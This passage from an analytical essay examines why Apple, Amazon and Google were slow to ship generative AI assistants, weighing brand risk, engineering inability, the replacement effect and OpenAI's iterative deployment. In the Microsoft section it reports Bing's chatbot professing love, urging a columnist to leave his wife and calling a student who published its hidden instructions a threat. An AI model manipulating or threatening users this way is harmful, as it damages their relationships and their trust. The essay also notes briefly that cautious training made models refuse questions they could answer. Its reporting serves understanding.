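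Google removed some of these answers and restricted the use of satire and forum posts as sources. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that the company had made more than a dozen technical improvements. She also said answers had broken Google's content rules on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries, though an answer can be false without breaking those rules. Google extended the feature to more than 100 countries that October and reported over 1.5 billion monthly users by spring 2025. Alphabet's shares did not fall as they had over Bard.

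Apple's failure involved a smaller feature but led to a stronger response. Its software combined several iPhone notifications into one short summary. In December 2024, a summary of BBC News alerts falsely stated that the man accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. The BBC complained, and more false news summaries followed. Apple first promised to label the summaries as written by software. In January 2025, about five weeks after the complaint, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple restored them later that year with a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

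In this case the false statement appeared as BBC news, so much of the damage threatened the BBC's reputation rather than Apple's. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm supplied the bad product. When they don't, part of the harm falls on others, and the firm responsible has less reason to be careful. Apple acted after the BBC, which had its own reputation to protect, made the error public.

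None of the three failures caused a visible lasting loss. Alphabet's revenue from search and related advertising rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023 and $198 billion in 2024. Apple's revenue in the first three months of 2025 was 5% higher than a year earlier. These totals are a crude measure, and both companies might have grown faster without the errors. But in the invented example above, waiting was justified only if the company faced a 10% chance of losing a tenth of a year's profits, and neither Google nor Apple suffered a loss close to that size.

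Defenders of the brand argument could say, with some justification, that the failures were mild because the companies had been careful. Google had spent years testing its models before it released Bard. Executives in 2022 may also have honestly overestimated the danger. They had reason to be nervous, because Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, was praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release in 2016, as Gizmodo recalled. A mistaken fear can delay a product as much as a justified one, but it is unlikely to last once a company has survived a few embarrassments.

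### What investors and company filings add

Three cases are too few to measure the cost of AI failures in general. Researchers try to measure it with event studies, which compare a company's share price around an incident with the price expected from the rest of the market's movements. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reported the most dramatic result, an average short-term loss of 21%. But it covered only five American firms, so one collapse could account for much of the average.

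Early estimates of how much AI failures hurt share prices may be too high, as similar estimates for cyberattacks seem to have been. Earlier studies found that cyberattacks hurt share prices, but *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* found no statistically significant effect across the market for incidents reported from 2012 to 2022. The results differed because the paper corrected for the increased volatility of prices around an incident and the tendency of different companies' shares to move together.

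*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) used a larger sample and a different event, the release of ChatGPT. It sorted American companies by their earlier ratings for environmental, social and governance practices. Over about two weeks, shares in companies with low ratings did 4 percentage points worse than shares in companies with high ones, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The effect was strongest among companies that used AI heavily and had poor ratings for privacy and data security. Options that pay out if a share price collapses also became relatively more expensive for shares in the poorly rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to charge for the risk of rare AI disasters before any took place.

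That supports the idea that investors value reputation, but it doesn't help much with Apple, Amazon or Google, because Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology firms to study companies that adopt AI rather than develop it. Their measure covers fines and lawsuits as well as lost trust.

Companies at least tell their investors that they are worried about AI. Listed companies in the United States must describe their main risks in an annual report called a 10-K. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting risks from AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026) gives the group's later count for 2025 as 83%. The most common worry was reputation, which 38% of the companies named. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) lists hallucinations, privacy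 and bias among the causes they gave.

The law firm Jones Walker cautions that companies write these passages defensively and with their peers' wording in mind, so the passages don't necessarily show what the companies fear most. A warning takes little effort to add and may help the company if an investor later sues.

A more demanding test is whether a company had warned of the kind of harm its AI went on to cause. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 1,901 incidents. It used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against human judgement. In 45% of cases, a company involved had already disclosed the relevant type of risk.

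Two of the three assistant makers had seldom disclosed the relevant risk. Amazon had done so in 8 of 150 incidents and Apple in 12 of 72. These incidents cover all kinds of AI, including systems that injured workers, and a company can warn about its reputation without mentioning AI. Even so, the low numbers are evidence against the claim that fear of AI errors held both companies back for years. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of that size. If so, the prospect of one seems unlikely to stop a release, unless managers care about embarrassment for reasons that have little to do with profit.

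### Errors that nobody notices

The main objection to treating brand risk as a safety pressure is that any caution it creates is about errors that are visible, funny or offensive, and these need not be the most harmful. A recommendation to put glue on pizza spreads online because it is obviously wrong, and for the same reason almost nobody will follow it. A wrong figure for a blood test is harder to notice, so people are more likely to act on it.

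In January 2026, 20 months after Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza and eating rocks, *The Guardian* reported that the feature was giving misleading health advice. It had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what specialists said they should do, and had given misleading ranges for liver tests. Google then removed its answers to some of the liver test questions. These errors could do far more damage than the advice about glue and rocks, but it took journalists and medical experts to find them.

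The economic theory has the same gap, because the bond works only if customers find out about poor quality. In the example with the $10 and $12 products, a margin of 10 cents kept the seller honest because every customer learned of poor quality within one period. If the chance of discovery is only 1% per period, the required margin rises to $10. (The margin is the $2 saved by cheating multiplied by *r*/*d*, where *r* is the interest rate and *d* is the chance of discovery.) An error that people notice a hundredth as often therefore needs a bond a hundred times as large, but the value of a company's name does not change with the type of error.

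Some harms pose little threat to a company even when they become public, because the people harmed are not its customers. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. They compare two incidents from November 2024. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Alphabet disclosed that type of harm in its filings both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but neither filing mentioned that type of harm. Filings are only a rough guide to what a company acts on, but one would expect this pattern if companies attend to harms that also hurt them.

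Publicity often brings no response. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents in a public database, nearly all of them drawn from media reports. Only 48, or 5%, were tagged as having a response from developers, users of the system or others in society.

One answer to the objection is that visible errors are often a sign of hidden ones, because the same process generates both. A search system that mistakes a joke for advice may also mistake a bad medical page for a good one. On this view, a company that fears looking ridiculous will also reduce dangerous errors.

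This is plausible before a release, when a company can't know which mistake will become notorious. It has to test widely or wait for a better model, and either should reduce both absurd and plausible errors. After a release, the company can see which mistakes people are sharing, correct those and leave the rest. If a product makes 100 absurd errors and 1,000 plausible ones, removing 90 of the absurd errors makes it look about 90% better but reduces the total by only 8%. Apple responded selectively to the BBC's complaint. It switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps but continued to summarise private messages, where a false summary might have only one reader and wouldn't draw a complaint from a broadcaster.

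## The view that the companies were unable, not cautious

The arguments from users' expectations and brand value both assume that Apple, Amazon and Google could have released their new assistants earlier and chose to wait. Sceptics think they had little choice. More than a dozen people who had worked on AI for Alexa told Goldman that a dysfunctional organisation and weak technology had delayed the new version. Over three dozen former Apple employees gave The Information a more mixed account of Siri, blaming both caution and dysfunction, according to *Report details turmoil behind Siri and Apple AI* (2023). If the sceptics are right, calling the delays "caution" flatters companies that were held back by old code, feuding departments, high running costs and fear of harming a profitable business.

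A company was cautious, rather than unable, if it had a working product and held it back.

The test is hard to apply because a language model may work on some requests and fail on others. Suppose no company would release a feature that succeeds less than 70% of the time, and a cautious company insists on 95% (both figures are invented). The time a company needs to reach 70% then depends on its ability. Caution accounts for the extra time needed to get from 70% to 95%, although a more able company would also make that improvement faster. Applying the test therefore requires evidence of how well each product worked at different times.

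### What Apple had in 2024

In June 2024 Apple promised that Siri would draw on the user's messages, emails and files, respond to whatever was on the screen, and take "hundreds of new actions" in and across apps. In Apple's example, a user could ask for the podcast Jamie recommended without remembering whether Jamie mentioned it in a text or an email. That autumn Apple used these features to advertise the iPhone 16. In one television commercial, someone asks Siri for the name of a man they met at a café a couple of months earlier.

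People disagree about how much of the software existed when Apple showed the features in a video. Bloomberg reported that Apple had "a barely working prototype." iPhone in Canada's *Insiders Say Apple’s Siri AI Demo Was Fiction* (2025) cites sources of John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball. They said the software was so slow that Apple had to assemble the scene about a mother's flight from several staged shots. Apple's executives rejected this and said the software was real, according to Benzinga's *Apple executives say reliability took priority over deadline amid Siri delay*.

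The best evidence is Gruber's firsthand account, which doesn't depend on anonymous sources or on Apple's word. At small press briefings after the June presentation, he watched Apple employees demonstrate other AI features live. When he asked whether a tool for rewriting emails gave the same result every time, the employee ran it again and a few words changed, which showed him that the software was working. *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (2025) points out that Apple showed reporters none of the personal Siri features live, either in June or at the iPhone launch in September. Every Apple Intelligence feature that had reached users by March 2025 had been among those demonstrated live. If Apple had a working version and was holding it back only because of high release standards, its staff could still have shown it on a prepared phone, so inability is the better explanation for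 2024.

### The postponement

The evidence for March 2025 is more mixed. Bloomberg had reported in February that bugs had pushed the features back from April to May. On 7 March Apple postponed them to "the coming year". The following week Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, told his staff at a meeting that the features worked between two-thirds and 80% of the time, according to Bloomberg's account in The Edge Malaysia, *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025). He said they weren't ready for the public, "even though our competitors might have launched them in this state or worse".

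The strongest evidence that Apple was cautious is that some of the software worked and Apple withheld it. Walker had a reason to flatter his team, which he said might be angry, embarrassed and burned out. His comparison with competitors therefore deserves some suspicion, but the success rate is more credible because it is unflattering.

A failure rate of 20% to 33% is close to what some people already tolerate. Mahmood and colleagues found that about 25% of requests to Alexa went wrong in older adults' homes, and most of those households kept the speaker. The comparison is rough, since nobody outside Apple knows how Walker's team counted failures, and the tasks were different. When Alexa plays the wrong song, the user hears it immediately. Gruber's example in Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) is a user who is told that their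 mother's flight lands at 4:30 when it lands at 1:30. The wrong time sounds as plausible as the right one, so the user doesn't discover the error until they reach the airport three hours late. For a feature like this, it seems reasonable to require reliability well above 80%, even if people tolerate worse from a speaker.

Gruber first praised Apple for choosing to be late rather than unreliable. By the following week he had concluded that the features could not be demonstrated "because they don't work". Walker's figure, which came out a few days later, suggests that the truth was between these two judgements.

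### How Apple's explanation changed

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave a fuller explanation in June 2025 in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025). He said Apple had planned two versions of the underlying design. The first was working shortly before the 2024 conference, and Apple had "high confidence" of releasing it by December or, failing that, the next spring. His team then spent months extending it to more actions and improving its search, but found that the design itself limited the quality they could reach, so they moved to the second version. In another interview he said the first one "didn't converge", meaning that further work was not bringing it up to the required standard. Apple thus considered its error rate unacceptable, and The Decoder's *Talent drain and dysfunctional leadership* also attributes the delay to high error rates in internal testing.

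A year later Mike Rockwell, who by then ran Siri, described what appears to be the same first version more generously. He said in 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* that it was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and could call software tools, and that "we had it working". But it fell short of "the vision", so the team rebuilt Siri from scratch. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) raised the complaint that a company with Apple's talent, and with rival models to study, should have known from the start what a real AI assistant would need.

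Over fifteen months, the stated reason for the delay changed from features that failed up to a third of the time to a working product that wasn't ambitious enough. Walker's account deserves the most weight because he gave it to colleagues at the time and included a failure rate. Rockwell spoke to reporters the week Apple unveiled the replacement, when it was natural to present the delay as a choice.

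Apple's decision in March 2025 not to release software that often failed is consistent with both caution and inability. Inability caused the delay if a more capable company in Apple's place would already have had a reliable product, and caution caused it if a less careful company would have released the same software. Both can be true, and Federighi's remark about convergence suggests that they were. The first version remained below Apple's standard for release, so either a lower standard or a better design would have shortened the delay.

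### New managers and Google's models

Apple's next steps fit the sceptics' account better. Tim Cook, its chief executive, had "lost confidence" in the ability of his head of AI, John Giannandrea, to deliver products, according to a Bloomberg report that Nusca (2025) summarised in *Apple makes changes to Siri leadership*. Cook moved Siri to Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset. *Apple knew its AI was failing* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) recounts that Rockwell wanted to remove Giannandrea altogether and report directly to Cook, but Federighi insisted that Siri and AI belong to his software group. Giannandrea later stepped down, and Apple hired Amar Subramanya to lead its work on AI models. Cook would have had little reason to replace his managers if he had believed they were prudently holding back a good product.

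For *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover*, published in April 2025, Wayne Ma of The Information spoke to more than half a dozen former members of Giannandrea's group, who blamed poor leadership. According to 9to5Mac, they singled out Walker for lacking ambition and an appetite for risk in designing future versions of Siri. This kind of caution differs from refusing to release an unreliable feature. Caution about what to build can cause inability, because managers who avoid risky projects for years may have nothing good to release when they need it.

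In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models", because Apple had judged Google's technology the "most capable foundation" available (Google and Apple, 2026). Nusca (2026), in *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri*, called this a "painful acknowledgement" that Apple's own AI was not the most capable. Apple later played down its dependence. It described the models as its own work, trained on its own data, though it had refined four of the five using Gemini's outputs, according to IDC (2026). Federighi added that Apple used none of the models that Google provides to its customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported. However the two companies divided the work, Apple would hardly have made the deal if its own models had been good enough. It released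 Siri AI eight months after the announcement, roughly what one would expect if it had been waiting for its engineering to work.

But the lack of a good model cannot have been the whole problem, because by the time of the postponement Siri could already pass difficult questions to ChatGPT if the user agreed. ChatGPT hallucinated too, and Apple accepted that risk in answers that came openly from another company. This fits Wernerfelt's theory that a company protects its own name most carefully. The arrangement also suggests that the hard part was connecting a model to private data and other apps, where a mistake could do more than misinform. Ma's report mentions Apple's "militant stance on user privacy" as a further obstacle. Protecting private data is a form of caution, though a different one from worrying about false answers.

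### Advertising a product that did not exist

None of Apple's explanations accounts for the advertising. A company whose main fear was disappointing its users would have waited until the features worked before advertising them, as Apple usually did. Gruber argued that Apple broke this habit because it needed a story about AI to tell investors and could demonstrate only features that everybody else had. Walker told his staff that the marketing department had wanted to promote the new Siri and that showing it so early had made the delay worse.

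Apple was therefore cautious about releasing software but careless about promising it. It promised the features in 2024 because it feared seeming behind, and it postponed them in 2025 because it feared releasing a bad product. The promises had added to that second fear. Before the postponement, Federighi was concerned that the features weren't working *as advertised*, so the commercials had raised the standard that the software had to meet. In the terms of Klein and Leffler's model, Apple had promised a quality it could not supply, and it was going to lose some trust whether it released the features or not.

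The risk to Apple's brand evidently did not protect the people who bought an iPhone 16 for its new Siri, some of whom later sued. They lost money rather than being misled by a chatbot, but the episode gives reason to doubt that a valuable brand makes a company careful in everything it does.

### Amazon's organisation

Amazon's case fits the sceptics' view more closely. Amazon demonstrated the new Alexa in September 2023 and told reporters that US customers would soon get a free preview. Nine months later, Goldman's sources said the software was still not ready for general release, and many of them had left the company partly because they doubted it ever would be.

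Former Amazon scientists described shortages of both data and chips. Amazon had trained its model on 3 trillion tokens, while Meta had used 15 trillion for Llama 3, a model from the same period. For fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks, Amazon had collected about one million examples and considered only half of them good, compared with Meta's 10 million. One former scientist blamed Amazon's insistence on having its own staff label data, which he said was slow and produced poor results. He also said that most of the team's chips were an older generation. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company had access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that the former scientists' information was out of date.

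The way Amazon was organised made these shortages worse. Alexa had employed 10,000 people before the latest layoffs, in large divisions such as music, shopping and the home, and each division had to negotiate separately with the team that built the model. A former product manager compared Alexa to "a mafia" in which employees obeyed their bosses to survive the next round of cuts. Another employee said managers allowed between two days and a week for tasks that could not be done in that time. In mid-2022 a senior data scientist gathered evidence that generative AI was coming and that Amazon should change its plans, but he couldn't persuade his directors.

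Two former employees told the Financial Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times, that Alexa's code was clunky and disorganised and that its engineers were "spread too thin". Mihail Eric, who left Alexa in 2021, complained publicly of poorly labelled data and outdated or missing documentation. Disgruntled former staff tend to remember the worst, and most of these sources were anonymous. Still, caution about a chatbot that appeared in late 2022 can hardly have caused documentation problems in 2021.

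Running costs gave Amazon another reason to wait. If a language model cost a tenth of a cent per request (an invented figure), 1.8 billion requests a day would cost about $660 million a year. A startup with a million equally active users would pay about $1.1 million. The cost per user is the same, but the startup could charge a subscription or limit free use. Amazon, however, had already sold hundreds of millions of devices to people who expected the assistant to be free. The Alexa division was reportedly losing billions of dollars a year before it added this expense. Former employees said Amazon prioritized its profitable cloud computing business over Alexa, which the company denied.

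Amazon said in its defence that nobody had attempted a change of this scale in a live service, and that it involved far more than adding a language model to the old Alexa. This is a fair point about integration, since Prasad said Alexa had to work with hundreds of outside services whose applications received billions of requests a week. But scale does not explain a small training set or slow labelling, and a company with Amazon's money could have fixed both.

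Amazon, like Apple, ended up using another company's model. By January 2025 the new Alexa included Claude, from the startup Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $8 billion. Goldman's sources had said that privacy concerns and internal politics kept the Alexa team from using Claude, but Amazon said this was false. If the sources were right, Amazon had access to a competitive model for some time, but internal obstacles kept it out of Alexa.

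### Google and the cost of replacing search

The sceptics' account fits Google much less well, at least for its chatbot. Google had announced LaMDA 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, and it released Bard within four months of deciding it had to respond. LaMDA made factual mistakes, but so did ChatGPT. Google was holding back, if the test is whether it had a working product.

That leaves open whether it did so for the sake of its users. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer would, because the new profits partly replace profits the monopolist already has. This is called the *replacement effect*. Suppose that Google earns 3 cents from the advertisements beside a typical search, and that a chatbot would earn 1 cent from answering the same question. A startup would gain 1 cent by answering it, while Google would lose 2 cents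 each time someone asked its chatbot instead of searching. The numbers are invented, but in 2022 Google had a highly profitable way to place advertisements beside search results and no comparable way to place them in a conversation.

Once a rival offers a chatbot, Google Search will lose some of those questions even if Google releases nothing. If a share *s* of them would go to the rival, Google earns an average of 3(1 − *s*) cents per question if it withholds its own chatbot and 1 cent if it releases one. Releasing is more profitable when *s* is above two-thirds. A company in this position would hold back a working chatbot for years, then hurry to release it once the company feared losing most of those users.

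In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the management scholar Clayton Christensen gave a related account of why successful companies miss new technologies. The new product is at first worse by existing customers' standards and earns a lower margin, so a well-run company sensibly gives it little priority. Newcomers sell it to people with different needs and improve it until the established company's customers want it too. Engineers at established disk-drive makers had often built early versions of the smaller drives that newcomers later used to overtake their employers, but the companies' main customers wanted more storage and weren't interested. Google was in a similar position in 2022. It had built the technology early, and a chatbot was worse than search at getting facts right, which is what people who search care about most.

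Dean gave reputation as Google's reason for waiting, while the commercial motive is an inference from the company's position. Either motive would have led Google to hold back a working chatbot, and the speed of its reversal doesn't show which mattered more. Competition weakens the replacement effect, but it may also have reduced the risk to Google's reputation, since by early 2023 millions of people had learned from ChatGPT that chatbots make things up. Still, it would be surprising if Google had ignored the threat to its search advertising income.

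The replacement effect explains less about the voice assistants. Google Assistant earned little from advertising compared with Search, yet it got its language model ten months after Bard. Alexa was losing money, so Amazon had few profits to replace and, by this logic, should have moved quickly. Apple is a less obvious case. *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI* (Liedtke, 2025) mentions search deals under which Google paid Apple $20 billion a year, and an assistant that answers questions itself could put some of that at risk. But Apple connected Siri to ChatGPT while those deals were in force, so the risk of losing that money doesn't seem to have stopped it.

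### How much each account explains

The table applies the test to each product. The last column gives the longest time the company could have been deliberately withholding a working product, measured from the first good evidence that it had one.

| Product | Months from ChatGPT to first release | Evidence of a working version | Months that caution could explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siri | 45 | March 2025, when it worked two-thirds to 80% of the time | Up to 18 |
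| Alexa | 28 | None by June 2024 | Up to 10 |
| Google's chatbot | 4 | May 2021 | All 4 |
| Google Assistant | 14 | None public before release | Unknown |

On these figures, caution explains at most 40% of Siri's delay and about a third of Alexa's. The true shares are probably smaller. Apple spent much of those 18 months rebuilding Siri and arranging to use Google's technology, work that a more capable company would have finished sooner or not needed at all. Siri's figure would rise to 27 months, or 60%, if the first version already worked in June 2024, as Federighi said, but that is hard to believe because Apple never demonstrated it live. Google delayed its chatbot entirely by choice, though it may have been protecting advertising income as well as users. Too little is public about the development of Google Assistant's replacement to tell how much of its 14-month delay was due to caution.

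### Whether the installed base caused the inability

A good reply to the sceptics is that the installed base itself made the engineering hard. Several former Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the long wait was largely due to the difficulty of combining Alexa's old, predictable software with language models. A startup had no such software to preserve. Even Alexa's enormous record of past requests was less useful than it looked, because customers had learned to talk to it in short commands, which one former scientist called "Alexa language". The team therefore had to generate examples of natural conversation artificially.

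Apple's first attempt seems to have had a similar problem, since it was an addition to the original Siri. On this reading, Apple and Amazon were unable to deploy sooner because they already had hundreds of millions of users, even if nobody at either company was being careful.

The reply convincingly explains some of Amazon's difficulties, but not the slow data labelling, the missing documentation or the managers who ignored a warning in 2022. It is weaker for Apple, which eventually discarded the old foundation and offered the result to many of the same users. This suggests that the obstacle was Apple's decision to build on old software rather than the users. Apple also seems to have known little about what those users did, which would have made it hard to protect their habits even if it wanted to. According to the former employees who spoke to The Information in 2023, Siri's leaders hadn't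 wanted to invest in tools for analysing how people used it, and engineers couldn't obtain basic details.

Even where companies were unable to deploy sooner, the delay was a poor substitute for caution. Engineers who spend a year making a language model work with old light switches and music services are not using that time to test whether the model gives dangerous medical advice. The delay also ends when the integration works, whether or not the assistant is safe. It may not recur, because once a company has rebuilt its assistant around a language model, it can switch to a newer model far more easily than it replaced the original software.

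## The view that early release was the better course

OpenAI has argued since before ChatGPT that a company learns how a language model fails mainly by letting people use it. If that is right, Apple and Amazon spent years working in private on problems that early users would have helped them find. Meanwhile, their customers kept using the old assistants and may have been no safer as a result.

### A free preview with a list of faults

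OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and asked people to report bad answers, with a contest for up to $500 in credits. Users chose to try it by visiting a website, and it had no earlier version, so its release couldn't cause a regression. Outages also mattered less because these users would be more patient than Alexa owners trying to turn on a light. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO admits ChatGPT risks* mentions that in the second week some visitors got a notice asking them to wait because there were too many requests.

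The announcement also listed ChatGPT's faults. The model sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, and it could fail a question and then answer it correctly once the user rephrased it. It usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions.

OpenAI gave three reasons why the false answers were hard to fix. The model had learned to produce the kind of answer that human trainers ranked highest, but this process had no source of truth to check the answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Trainers also wrote sample answers for it to imitate, but the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, and the trainers could write only what they knew themselves. A few more months of private testing would not have removed any of these obstacles, so there was no obvious later date for OpenAI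 to release the model.

Ten days after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman warned against relying on it for anything important. He said it was "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness". He recommended it for creative inspiration and advised against using it for factual questions.

The launch of ChatGPT was not a carefully designed experiment. The Atlantic, quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), reported that many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had happened. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

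### The argument for small steps

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*. It releases each model to the public, watches what happens and uses the lessons to make the next one safer. The company's main arguments are that laboratory tests miss how people really use a model and that society adapts better to a series of small changes than to one large one.

There is some good evidence for the first reason. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes two years of giving developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it caught hundreds of people misusing the model in a much wider range of ways, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had also limited the length of the generated text, expecting propagandists to want long articles. In a pilot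 study, such limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. These examples are convincing because the company had made specific predictions and real use showed that they were wrong.

However, OpenAI learned much of this from a fairly small group. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and the company dropped the waitlist only when it was more confident that it could detect misuse. ChatGPT skipped that stage, which matters because common faults show up quickly even in a small test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault occurs once in 10,000 messages and each user sends ten messages a day. On the first day, a test with 10,000 users would produce about ten examples, and a release to a million users would produce about 1,000. The company could find the fault that day in either case, but if the repair takes a week, the fault affects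 about 70 messages in the test and 7,000 in the full release.

A large release is better for finding rare faults. If each user sends ten messages a day, a fault that occurs once in ten million messages would appear about once a day among a million users, but only once in 100 days among 10,000. Someone also has to notice the fault. If users report one occurrence in a hundred, even the larger release would take about 100 days to produce a report. Users could report a much smaller share of subtle errors, such as a plausible but wrong dose of a medicine.

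This reasoning favours starting small and expanding. OpenAI described its own policy this way a few months later in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), where it wrote of releasing systems to "a steadily broadening group of people". OpenAI could defend the ChatGPT launch by pointing out that developers had already been using closely related models, so the launch was a smaller step than it looked from outside.

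The second reason, about society, is harder to test. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, gives people and governments time to understand the technology and regulate it "while the stakes are relatively low". Developing such a system in secret and then releasing it would leave society with one chance to get things right. This seems sensible, and ChatGPT did make many people think about AI who hadn't before. But nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited, and it is debatable whether a product that gained a million users in five days was a gradual change for anyone except developers.

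Much of the disagreement is about how smoothly AI improves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test" for people in the field. Those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn from a weak system before building a strong one, while those who expected a sudden jump thought the release brought it closer and taught little about how to survive it. OpenAI sides with the first group, though it concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

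OpenAI has not abandoned the argument for early release. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out, but added that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. In an interview that August, summarised in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *奥特曼：AI仍未到“iPhone时刻* (2026), he said that the predicted end of the world had not arrived and that forecasts should take this into account. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected catastrophe from the models released so far, but most people who worry about catastrophe are concerned about stronger models.

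In his latest statement, at a New York Times conference on 18 November 2026, Altman said that contact with the real world was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, reported that he also said there that the race between AI companies called for "more caution, not less caution". The two remarks are compatible if caution means testing more before each release and taking smaller steps.

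### Microsoft's chatbot

OpenAI was small and had almost no existing consumer users, and either could explain why it moved quickly. Microsoft helps separate the two explanations because in early 2023 it was one of the largest companies in the world, but its search engine, Bing, handled only about 3% of searches.

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, using a newer OpenAI model. The move made good commercial sense. In the earlier example, a search earns 3 cents and a chatbot's answer earns 1 cent. Microsoft had 3 of every 100 searches, worth 9 cents, and would earn a dollar if its chatbot answered all 100. Google had roughly 90, and if its own chatbot answered those, its revenue from them would fall from $2.70 to 90 cents.

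Microsoft used a waitlist, which more than a million people joined within two days. Some of those it admitted soon had disturbing conversations. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. After a student published its hidden instructions, it called the student a threat. It insisted to another user that the year was still 2022 and insulted him when he disagreed.

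Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. On 17 February it limited conversations to five exchanges, and each user to 50 exchanges a day. It began to relax the limits four days later.

Supporters of early release can claim Microsoft's release as a success. The company discovered an unexpected use, found a crude remedy within ten days and kept the product going, and most of the people affected had asked to try it. But a few paid testers told to keep talking would probably have found the problem, since it doesn't take a million users to produce a two-hour conversation.

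The installed base explains Microsoft's behaviour in this case better than the value of its brand does. Its name was also on Windows and Office, and Tay had already embarrassed it, so concern for its brand should have made it careful. Microsoft took longer with products that people depended on for work. It announced an assistant for Word, Excel and its other office programs in March 2023, tested it first with 20 business customers and did not put it on general sale to large businesses until November. Both products used OpenAI's models, but the office assistant also had to handle confidential files, which would have slowed its release anyway.

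### Why Meta withdrew Galactica

Releasing a language model with no existing users still went badly for Meta, the owner of Facebook. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific text, for tasks such as summarising research and writing encyclopedia articles. Scientists quickly got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days, even though it had warned on the website that the model could hallucinate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it".

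ChatGPT had the same fault and became a sensation. LeCun offered one explanation in January 2023, although he was talking about BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had released in August 2022. He said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. For example, it would change the subject if a user asked about religion. This may explain why few people cared about BlenderBot, but Galactica attracted plenty of attention. LeCun also said that Meta and Google had a lot to lose from systems that make things up. A Google employee quoted in the same article said that OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" and could get away with more.

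The public probably judged Meta more harshly, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Meta left BlenderBot up after it made racist remarks. Meta's promises probably mattered too. It had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where an invented reference defeats the purpose, and BlenderBot as an experiment in conversation. OpenAI likewise promised little more than a conversation, so by the logic of Klein and Leffler's model, a false answer harmed it less. ChatGPT was also a better product for most people, so comparing it with Galactica can't settle how much each factor mattered.

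### What a warning can and can't do

If low expectations make early release acceptable, users must actually have them. Altman's messages were mixed. He warned against using ChatGPT for facts, but at its launch he had predicted that people would "soon" have assistants that answer questions and give advice. Three months after the launch, a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed a court document citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He told the judge he had not known that it could make up cases.

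One careless lawyer doesn't show how often warnings fail, and some experimental evidence suggests they can work if they come with the doubtful answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. This kind of warning requires software that can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong. In 2022, ChatGPT gave true and false answers in much the same tone, with a general notice about accuracy elsewhere on the page.

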